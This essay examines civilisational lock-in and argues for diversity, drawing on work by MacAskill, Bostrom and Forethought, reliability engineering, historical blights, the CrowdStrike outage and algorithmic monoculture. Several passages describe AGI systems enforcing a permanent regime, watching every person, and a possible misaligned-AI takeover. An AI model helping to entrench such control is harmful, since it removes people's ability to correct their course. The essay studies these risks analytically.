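# Lock-in and the value of diversity: why a single uniform path for civilisation could be catastrophic

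## The argument and its terms

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for a civilisation have a non-trivial probability than before. Researchers who study humanity's long-term prospects worry particularly about one form, in which all of civilisation permanently commits to a single set of values, governing institution or way of living. A hidden flaw in the shared arrangement would harm everyone at once, and no society living differently would remain to show the others their mistake. The worry predates the current wave of AI, but AI has strengthened it, because machines that enforce rules without tiring or dying may make such a commitment technically possible.

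Suppose that every country has adopted the same decent constitution, under which people live in peace, eat well and mostly do as they please. Its drafters feared what medicine might do to human nature, so they limited how far anyone may alter a human mind or body. The limit is a mistake, because it rules out lives much better than any the citizens have known. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a constitution could outlast every wish to amend it. The government builds an AI system to enforce the text, gives it command of the army and the police, keeps copies of it in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted. The citizens are content, and because every country has the same limit, they can't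 see anyone living better without it. They therefore have little reason to suspect that it is a mistake.

### The vocabulary

A civilisation's *trajectory* is its long-run course, including its values, institutions and way of life. Spreading across the stars under many governments would be one trajectory, and farming on Earth for a million years would be another. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord quantifies this by plotting how good humanity's situation is at each moment. The value of the whole future is the area under that curve, and the value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. Under the flawed constitution, the curve stays above zero for ever, and the loss is the area between it and a higher curve that the citizens never experience.

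A *uniform path* is a trajectory on which all societies have the same values, institutions or critical systems. Societies can be uniform in one respect and differ in others. For example, countries with different religions and laws might all run their power grids on one AI system.

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a powerful enough machine could each be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those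 values and the people who held them would together count as a singleton, even without a government in the ordinary sense.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. People can survive such a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control, creates a nearly worthless future and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. If the constitution permanently reduces what civilisation might have achieved by a twentieth, the loss is vast but doesn't meet the definition, because it isn't most of the future's value; a reduction of nine-tenths would make the contented world an existential catastrophe.

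*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, a state could run its courts, army and power stations without employing anyone. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume AGI in this sense throughout Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), though they think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability.

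### Two definitions of lock-in

Writers disagree about what lock-in is. Ord applies the term where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by probabilities. For them, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather and the exact genes of future people as random. Merely discovering how things were always going to turn out therefore does not count as lock-in.

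The two definitions lead to different conclusions about a society that has debated its values for ten thousand years. Any citizen may propose a change, a simple majority can pass it, and new arguments get a fair hearing. But its people have already heard so many arguments that the well-informed observer puts the chance of any major change close to zero. This society has locked nothing in by Ord's test, because changing course would be easy, but it has by the probability test, because hardly any uncertainty remains. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that this is awkward for them, because their definition does not distinguish this thoughtful society from one that rashly made somebody's first guess permanent.

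They accept this drawback because applying Ord's test means deciding who is able to change what, which is often hard. For example, AI police who hold all the weapons but were built to dislike any amendment to the constitution could in one sense change it tomorrow, but they never will. MacAskill likewise thinks the term should cover rulers who could alter their society but won't, and he regards them as central examples. He also wants it to cover turning points after which plenty still changes. He argues that whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives might affect the whole future, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition. A definition based on persistence alone fits that case badly. *What is Lock-In?*, a survey by the group Formation Research, uses such a definition, under which any feature that stays stable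 for a long time is locked in, including the Great Wall of China.

The probability definition is better for arguing about diversity because it covers the cases of the unwilling police and the dominant power. Ord's question still matters, because a society that may have chosen wrongly needs to know whether it would respond if it found out. The debating society and the one under AI police differ completely in this respect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can also express this difference, since they point out that an institution can be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The debating society is stable in this way, which is hardly a cause for alarm.

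### Uniform, permanent, centralised

Discussions of lock-in often conflate uniformity (everyone is alike), permanence (no one can change) and centralisation (one authority decides). The flawed constitution combines all three, which makes it a vivid but slightly misleading example.

Centralisation does not require uniformity. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", since its inhabitants could pursue very different aims, as people do in a liberal democracy. Centralisation also does not guarantee permanence. Even a world dictator might later give up power or change their mind, though MacAskill doubts that dictators are much inclined to.

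Uniformity can also arise without anyone choosing it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, describes a galaxy of digital beings in constant military competition that nobody can stop. The most ambitious, aggressive and hard-working beings spread at the expense of the rest, until most of the galaxy belongs to beings that do little except strive for resources.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that *global value lock-in* has happened once all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced subset of the earlier possibilities and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The subset may contain several rival creeds, so these actors can still disagree after lock-in. Lock-in also need not last forever, since they count one that lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

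With centralisation set aside, uniformity and permanence give four kinds of world.

| | Reversible | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | Every country adopts one constitution, which lapses unless voters renew it every thirty years | One constitution covers the world, and AI systems that nobody can retrain enforce it |
| **Diverse** | Today's states, which copy one another, overtake one another and lose citizens to one another | Rival powers hold separate star systems that none of the others can conquer |

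Permanent diversity is the least familiar of the four. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty and commit never to encroach on one another, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. If they are, MacAskill adds, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that groups could cause a lock-in just by sending waves of colonists in different directions, if worldwide coordination became impossible from then on.

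A world like this is much safer from a single flaw in everyone's values. But any one society in it can be as stuck as the world under the flawed constitution, and its neighbours can no longer conquer it or force it to reform. Forethought notes that a future divided among groups could achieve almost any fraction of its possible value, depending on how much of the cosmos goes to groups that use it well. Diversity alone therefore does not make a permanent arrangement good, because it lowers the chance that everything is put to its best use as well as the chance of a total loss.

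### The premises

The case against a permanent uniform path rests on five premises.

1. A path can become permanent.
2. A uniform path exposes every society to the same flaw.
3. Nobody knows which path is best, so alternatives have option value.
4. Alternatives that some societies already follow help people to find errors and correct them.
5. These losses outweigh what civilisation gains by unifying.

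Bostrom's short paper already contains much of this argument. In a divided world, other states remain when one goes bad, but a singleton that goes bad takes the whole civilisation with it. This is premise 2, which he puts as "All the eggs are in one basket." He then lists what can happen to a badly run state in a divided world: rivals overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and its reformers can point to a place where life is better. This is premise 4, and Bostrom observes that none of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton. He allows, as an exception, that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore reasons against uniformity, and against central authority only to the extent that it makes its subjects alike.

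Premises 2 and 3 describe separate routes to catastrophe. Premise 2 leads to a sudden failure that everyone shares. If all countries ran their power grids on one AI system, as in the earlier example, a rare input that shut it down would cut power everywhere, and no country would have a working grid from which to send help. This could happen on a path that was otherwise the best available, or on one that people intended to revise the following year but had not yet revised. Premise 2 can therefore lead to catastrophe without premise 1, provided that the failure is bad enough to make recovery impossible.

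Premise 3 leads to permanent mediocrity, in which nobody has to suffer. The world under the flawed constitution is an example. *What is Lock-In?* reports that Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a world that people misguidedly want and that falls far short of what they could have achieved. The world under the flawed constitution is one of these too if its shortfall is large enough. This route does depend on premise 1, because people who can leave a mediocre path, and do leave once they see its faults, lose only the time they spent on it.

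*Option value* is the expected gain from still being able to choose an alternative after learning more. Suppose two constitutions look equally promising, but one would lead to a future worth 100 and the other to a future worth 60, and a century of experience would reveal which is which. A civilisation that commits to one today can expect 80. A civilisation that keeps both options open and later picks the better one gets 100, minus any value lost by waiting, so keeping the choice open is worth up to 20. It is worth nothing if nobody learns anything in that century, or if those in power learn the answer and ignore it. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about how likely these failures are.

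Premise 4 is about where the learning comes from. If all countries shared a constitution that lapsed every thirty years, they could vote to replace it each time. But they would have no working example of an alternative, so they would have to judge the alternatives from descriptions alone.

Premise 5 is the best target for a sceptic, because independent states may be unable to solve some problems that a single authority could, such as dangerous arms races. A thought experiment from Forethought weighs this advantage of a single authority against its drawbacks. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If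 a surviving civilisation without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, staying divided has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99 and uniting has a value of 95, so the world government is the worse choice by 4.

Forethought stipulates both percentages for the example, and the conclusion depends on which is larger. If the world government had removed a 10% risk of extinction, staying divided would have been worth 90 and uniting 95, so uniting would have been right. The conclusion depends just as much on the 5% loss persisting "at all future times". If later generations could undo the damage within a few centuries, the loss would shrink to almost nothing over a future of millions of years, while extinction would still be permanent. For slow losses of this kind, the case against unifying is only as strong as premise 1.

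## How a path could become permanent

History so far counts against premise 1. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. Even Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, called it the weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, because he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, fills much of that gap. It examines why past governments fell and whether AGI could remove each cause.

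### Why regimes have ended

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how foreign intervention, new technology, internal revolt and the death of leaders can threaten a regime. Foreigners can bring down a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. New technology can favour people with different values, as when farming drew people into larger groups and made hierarchy more useful. Revolts succeed when the army and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat them.

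Scholars disagree about how much the death of leaders matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to the podcast *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Sandberg, the podcast's guest, disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to model how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, and he estimated that ending ageing would add about four years to the average authoritarian ruler's roughly twelve years in power. He said that few dictators die at home in bed and that most are overthrown by the ambitious people around them. His model was informal, and five years later Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still described its published results as forthcoming.

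Autocratic regimes also tend to survive when their leaders die naturally in office. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. Their article *When Dictators Die* concludes that such deaths rarely lead to regime change. According to their 2016 piece for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Part of this gap must be because the leaders who died in office had ruled for sixteen years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so their regimes were already well entrenched.

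Ending ageing would therefore do little, on its own, to make the typical dictatorship permanent, but lock-in depends on the exceptional ones. Death is the main way personalist rulers leave office once they have held it for twenty years, according to a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). If dictators did not age and faced the same risk of losing power every year, with an average reign of sixteen years, about one in 500 would still be in office after a century. Sandberg found that the risk falls as rulers get rid of their competitors, so more would remain in power. Dictators' average age has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, though better medicine is only one of the explanations he considers.

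All of these figures come from rulers who needed other people. The dictators Sandberg studied fell because someone else commanded the troops, but a ruler with AGI might not have to rely on anyone.

### Storing values without errors

A regime meant to last for millions of years first needs a lasting record of its original goals. Writing helped societies keep such records, but it captures very little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI would make it possible to preserve a whole mind and put new questions to it. The mind might be a software copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years asking the founders how their rules should apply in difficult cases. The same method would work for a religion, a ban on certain weapons or a commitment to democracy, so the values need not be simple.

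The stored mind would be a very long string of digits, and hardware sometimes corrupts digits. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore any digit that disagrees with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and that the regime compares its copies annually. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two fail in the same year:

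3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

More copies make a wrong majority much rarer.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority each year | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 2.9 million years |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 82 million years |

Each extra pair of copies reduces the risk about thirtyfold. Storing a mind would take a huge number of digits, so it would need more copies than this, but not unmanageably more. Error-correcting codes use storage more efficiently than plain copying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that redundancy can also protect calculations, and that the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

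The calculation multiplies 0.01 by 0.01, which is valid only if one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is reasonable for small hardware faults, but not for a meteor that hits the building holding all the copies. If some event has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the average wait for a failure can't exceed a thousand years, even with a million copies.

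The remedy is to put the copies far apart and replace any that are lost. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, and Ord puts the existential risk from all of them at about 1 in 10,000 this century. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten humans mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops. A civilisation of machines with nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared.

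### Preventing drift

An AI system's values could still change as it learns, even if they are stored perfectly. The system must take in new facts and adapt to new situations to be useful. If its values are closely connected to the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them. The concepts in its goals might also shift. For example, a system built to protect "the people" would have to decide whether software copies of human brains count as people.

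Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the regime keep the original mind unchanged and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case comes up. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The fresh copy has had no time to drift, but someone has to brief it, and the briefing could sway its judgement. The regime could therefore start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and have them debate the answer. For everyday work, the regime could reset systems to a tested state as often as possible. Systems that needed long experience would work under supervisors that hadn't been exposed to the same material.

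Some questions might still divide the copies or turn them against their original principles. A regime that feared drift above all could settle for a tolerable answer and forbid its systems to consider those questions. It could also stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress. The three authors are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. This possibility is alarming because a regime that bans the arguments most likely to change its values will also ban those that could show its values to be wrong.

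The weak point in this scheme is that the judges are copies of one another. A majority vote removes random drift, just as it removes random errors in storage. But if a bad argument exploits a flaw in the original mind, it will probably convince nearly every copy, so the vote won't correct the error. Varying the briefings helps only if the flaw shows up under some of them and not others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to total stability, but they acknowledge that they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift.

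### Enforcing them

Rulers today depend on soldiers, engineers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AGI systems could do all their jobs. If these systems were *aligned*, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals their makers intended, a mutiny or a general strike would no longer threaten the regime.

Active resistance would be hard too. In the most extreme case, the regime could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, computer hardware that roughly matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the price to fall a long way. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. A regime that already dominated the world might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. New inventions would pose little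 threat to it either, because a powerless group would need an implausibly large advantage to overcome it.

Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. The three authors think that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could make do with human-level systems, study them slowly and at great expense, and ban any competing AI that was more capable but less reliable. If alignment fails altogether, they think a world ruled by misaligned AI is more likely than a return to ordinary politics. Their main worry about enforcement is computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system and much less to a divided one.

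### Lock-in escape velocity

The point of no return could come well before anyone has all the technology needed to build a permanent institution. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of holding power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Leaders can reach escape velocity only if they keep reducing their risk of losing power per year. If the risk stays at 5% per decade, they will almost certainly lose power within a thousand years. If it is instead 5% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, and 5% in each later period, with each period twice as long as the last, they have about a 42% chance of surviving seventeen periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, their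 chance of lasting for ever is about 90%. Past regimes had no means of reducing the risk per year indefinitely.

MacAskill describes several technologies that could supply the means. The first is immortality, which becomes much more potent when a ruler can also be copied. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The ambitious colleagues who bring down most of Sandberg's dictators would then have been Stalin too. (They might still have quarrelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that each copy of a human mind might pursue its own happiness.)

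Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely approved of the regime and wouldn't need to be monitored. Even without a dictator, a well-meaning generation could end moral progress by choosing its children's values, if that progress happens partly because children don't inherit all of their parents' values.

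People might even make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith. Others might come under social pressure to make their loyalty to a party or a moral code irrevocable. This would matter most if the same people held power for thousands of years.

### Rivals and borders

These technologies protect a regime from internal threats, but a national government would still face threats from other countries. Suppose a state has a 1% chance each year of falling to foreigners and a 1% chance of falling to its own people, so that it lasts about fifty years on average. AI police that eliminated the internal risk would raise that average to about a century. A world government with the same police would face neither risk. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)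 that without competing states, and with AI to help enforce it, the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time.

If one power dominated Earth, its only remaining outside rivals would be aliens. Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that any such power would have to compete with them in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable order, but by their definition a billion years is more than enough to count as lock-in. Hanson's more damaging objection is that one power could impose its values everywhere only if a single AI improved itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which he doubts will happen.

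A path could also become permanent without a world government. The permanently divided galaxy described earlier would depend on *defence-dominance*, where holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage on Earth until attackers found ways round them. Rival countries might achieve a similarly stable division by treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the terms.

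If people divided up the galaxy, its diversity would depend on how they shared out the stars. If ownership went to whoever arrived first, the most powerful group at the time could take nearly everything, and an auction would favour the richest. People could claim the stars soon after AI began to accelerate technology. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

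A commenter on MacAskill's summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...*, doubts that any culture could stay uniform across distant settlements. Messages can't travel faster than light, so the settlements couldn't keep in regular contact and would drift apart. This would be a serious problem for an empire of human colonists. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if each expedition carried the same error-corrected minds, each could stay true to the original without contact, and the settlements could even agree in advance on how to resolve differences if they met again. The objection therefore succeeds only if the methods for preventing drift fail.

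### Feasible and likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that a well-resourced group could achieve extreme stability if it tried. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They put more weight on the weaker claim that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%. They are most confident about storing information and suppressing rivals, and less confident about aligning AI and keeping its values from drifting.

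Rulers have often tried to entrench their power, and MacAskill thinks they would be more tempted if they expected to live for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AGI might speed up political upheaval so much that people would want far more stability just to live out their lives in safety. They also note that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, society will eventually enter one. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. The yearly chance could change, but keeping it close to zero for ever would itself be a form of stability. However, they think that getting rival powers to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the cost, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't change.

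MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A future that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 has a variance of 2,500. If events this century shifted the odds to four to one, in either direction, the variance would be 1,600, about a third lower. On this view, events this century matter a great deal but leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The figure is a personal judgement. In his summary, MacAskill says he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will occur, though he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three.

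If there are moral truths that intelligent beings tend to discover, careful reflection might also lead societies to similar values from almost any starting point. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this possibility seriously and accept that it would limit their claim, since institutions could then stabilise many different sets of values only by refusing to pursue some philosophical questions. Such convergence would make permanence much less worrying for a society that keeps reflecting, but it would not help people whose rulers had banned the questions.

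## Why uniformity turns one failure into a failure of everyone

Even a well-chosen path can fail, and the damage then depends on how many societies fail together. Suppose civilisation consists of ten societies, each with a 10% chance of collapsing within a century. Survivors can rebuild a collapsed society, so civilisation ends only if all ten collapse in the same century. This kind of danger, which civilisation survives if at least one society does, is a *best-shot case*.

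If the societies' fates are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the societies are so alike that whatever destroys one destroys them all, the chance is 10%. The expected number of collapses is one per century in both worlds, because ten risks of 10% add up to one whether or not the collapses coincide. Citizens who looked only at their own society's risk would therefore have no reason to prefer either world. Premise 2 is a claim about how often collapses coincide, and it can be true even if uniformity doesn't make any individual society less safe.

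### Common causes

Real societies fall somewhere between these extremes. They have different laws and customs, but they breathe the same air and often buy the same machines. Backup systems in complex equipment can also be only partly independent. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of its hydraulic systems at once, because their pipes ran close together through the tail and fragments of an exploding engine cut every one. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several units fail together because they share a flaw or a dependence.

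Engineers allow for such failures by splitting each unit's risk into a part of its own and a part in common with the rest. The common part, as a share of the whole, is the *common-cause fraction*. Suppose it is 5% for the ten societies. Of each society's 10% risk, 0.5 percentage points then come from shocks that hit all ten, and 9.5 come from its own troubles. Civilisation ends if a common shock arrives or if all ten happen to fail separately:

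0.005 + 0.995 × 0.095¹⁰ ≈ 0.005

The second term is less than one in ten billion, so almost all of the 0.5% risk comes from the common shock. Different numbers of societies and different common-cause fractions give these chances of total collapse:

| Societies | Nothing in common | 1% in common | 5% in common | 20% in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
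| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

With a common-cause fraction of 5%, adding a third society more than halves the risk, but going from five societies to ten barely changes it. With that many societies, reducing the common-cause fraction from 5% to 1% cuts the risk to a fifth. Past the first few societies, making them more different therefore reduces the risk much more than adding others.

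Suppose all ten societies adopted a better system that reduced each inhabitant's risk of living through a collapse from 10% to 2%. Everyone would be five times safer. But because everyone would depend on the same system, there would be a 2% chance per century that its failure ended civilisation, which is four times the risk with ten diverse societies.

The uniform system is better only if it makes each inhabitant safer by a factor of more than one divided by the common-cause fraction. It must be more than twenty times safer if that fraction is 5%, and more than five times safer if it is 20%. Supporters of a uniform system could therefore argue either that it would be extraordinarily safe or that the supposedly diverse societies are already much alike.

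They could also reply that the comparison ignores the people who suffer in ordinary collapses. The diverse world averages one collapse per century, and the uniform world averages 0.2 (ten societies at 2% each). Diversity therefore adds 0.8 collapses per century but lowers the chance of total collapse by 1.5 percentage points. That is worthwhile if having nobody left to rebuild is worse than about 53 ordinary collapses (0.8 ÷ 0.015). Someone who cares about the next million years will easily accept this, but the uniform system is the better choice for anyone who cares only about people now alive.

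### Rebuilding

In the model, survivors rebuild every collapsed society by the start of the next century. Over long periods, the result depends mostly on this assumption. At a risk of 0.5% per century, the diverse civilisation has a 22% chance of having ended after 5,000 years, compared with 64% for the uniform one at 2%. But if nobody ever rebuilds, the chance that all ten diverse societies have gone by then is about 95%. Without rebuilding, diversity reduces the risk of an early end, but the safer uniform system is more likely to survive over long periods.

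Some species of butterfly depend on the same process. They live in small groups around separate meadows, and a single storm or a disease of the plants they feed on can wipe out a group. Occasionally the wind carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. Ecologists call such a set of groups a *metapopulation*, and it can outlive every one of its parts. In the simplest model, which the ecologist Richard Levins published in 1969, the share of meadows with butterflies settles at

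1 − (rate at which groups die out ÷ rate at which groups found new ones)

If a butterfly species lives in groups, each in its own meadow, its survival depends on how fast groups die out and how fast they found new ones. If groups die out at a rate of 10% a year and each could found new ones at a rate of 30% a year when surrounded by empty meadows, two-thirds of the meadows have butterflies at any time. If the founding rate falls below 10%, the species disappears.

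*Mitigating x-risk through modularity* examines whether humanity could survive in the same way. It sets out three conditions: a catastrophe in one part of civilisation must not usually strike the others, survivors must be able to resettle lost places, and they must do so faster than the parts collapse. The essay describes Anders Sandberg's model, from the unpublished manuscript *Grand Futures*, of a civilisation spread among the stars. With fairly reasonable rates of resettlement, the modelled civilisation lasts into the distant future even though its individual settlements remain fragile.

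Sandberg assumes that the settlements' risks are fully independent, which is the most favourable case. Neither having more settlements nor rebuilding them quickly helps against a shock that destroys them all at once. If such a shock had a 0.5% chance of happening each century, it would end civilisation after 20,000 years on average. A civilisation would have to keep removing shared causes of failure to last for millions of years.

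How much separation helps depends on the danger. According to *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, it would probably help to some extent against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and "robust totalitarianism". It is unlikely to help against unaligned AI, exploding stars, some scientific experiments that go wrong, or the collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread through space. An AI that had overpowered one society could pursue the others. The essay considers escaping in a ship too fast to catch or disguised as an asteroid, but finds neither idea promising. It includes engineered pandemics among the dangers that separation would reduce, but it also cites Ord's doubt that settling space would do much about the greatest risks of the coming century, and gives engineered pandemics as an example.

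Societies also have to be separated in ways that suit the particular danger. Ten countries with different religions and constitutions could still all starve if a cloud of dust blocked the sunlight their crops needed. The essay imagines designing one safe city for each kind of catastrophe. A city meant to survive a pandemic would have very strict borders and earn its living from something like software, which needs few visitors. A city meant to survive a nuclear war might have open borders, but it would need food that grows without sunlight and friendly relations with everyone who had missiles.

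This makes variety hard to plan, because nobody knows every danger in advance. A commenter on the essay points out that Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers about as high as the risk from engineered pandemics. A civilisation can build shelters only against threats that someone has thought of, but if its societies differ in many ways, one of those differences might let some of them survive a threat that nobody foresaw.

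### Two blights and a bad update

Potato growers plant pieces of old potatoes, so all the plants of a variety are clones. By the 1840s about three million people in Ireland lived mainly on potatoes, and the poorest mostly grew a variety called the Lumper. Potato blight, a disease caused by a mould-like organism, reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop and most of the next. About a million people died, at least another million emigrated, and the population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851.

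The Lumper was only part of the problem, because blight also killed most of the other potato varieties that Europeans grew. Belgium lost an even larger share of its potatoes than Ireland did in 1845, but its death toll was in the tens of thousands. Belgians relied less on potatoes, so having a varied diet mattered more than planting different kinds of potato. British policy also made the Irish famine much worse, since Ireland kept exporting food while its people starved.

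American maize farmers in 1970 could choose from many brands of hybrid seed, but about 85% of the country's maize shared a trait that stopped the plants from producing fertile pollen. Seed companies had bred it in from a Texas strain because it saved them the cost of removing the tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease spread from Florida to the Midwest in one summer and destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth roughly a billion dollars. The companies still had seed without the trait, and within two years they had largely switched back to that seed.

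A shared software fault can crash many computers within minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, and many couldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then airlines had grounded flights and hospitals had postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The crashed machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, though many ran essential services. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it could reach the rest, although its customers would still run the same software.

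None of these failures was total, and in each case recovery relied on something outside the uniform part. Farmers had seed without the Texas trait, and technicians could look up the repair on computers that still worked. Ireland received some grain from abroad, although far too little. If the whole world followed a single uniform path, there would be nothing outside it to draw on.

### A better algorithm that makes things worse

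Uniformity can do harm even without a hidden weakness or an unexpected shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked person on its list whom the first hasn't hired.

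Suppose there are three applicants, one of whom is a star, and the firms care only about hiring the star. These illustrative figures give the chance that each method puts the star in each place:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Algorithm | 64% | 24% | 12% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires the star unless the algorithm ranks the star third. This happens 88% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm misses the star 40% of the time. The second firm's recruiters then judge the two remaining applicants independently and prefer the star 72.5% of the time. Both firms therefore miss the star only 40% × 27.5% = 11% of the time, and one of them hires the star 89% of the time. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but using separate recruiters gives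 slightly better results because the second firm makes an independent judgment instead of taking the algorithm's second choice.

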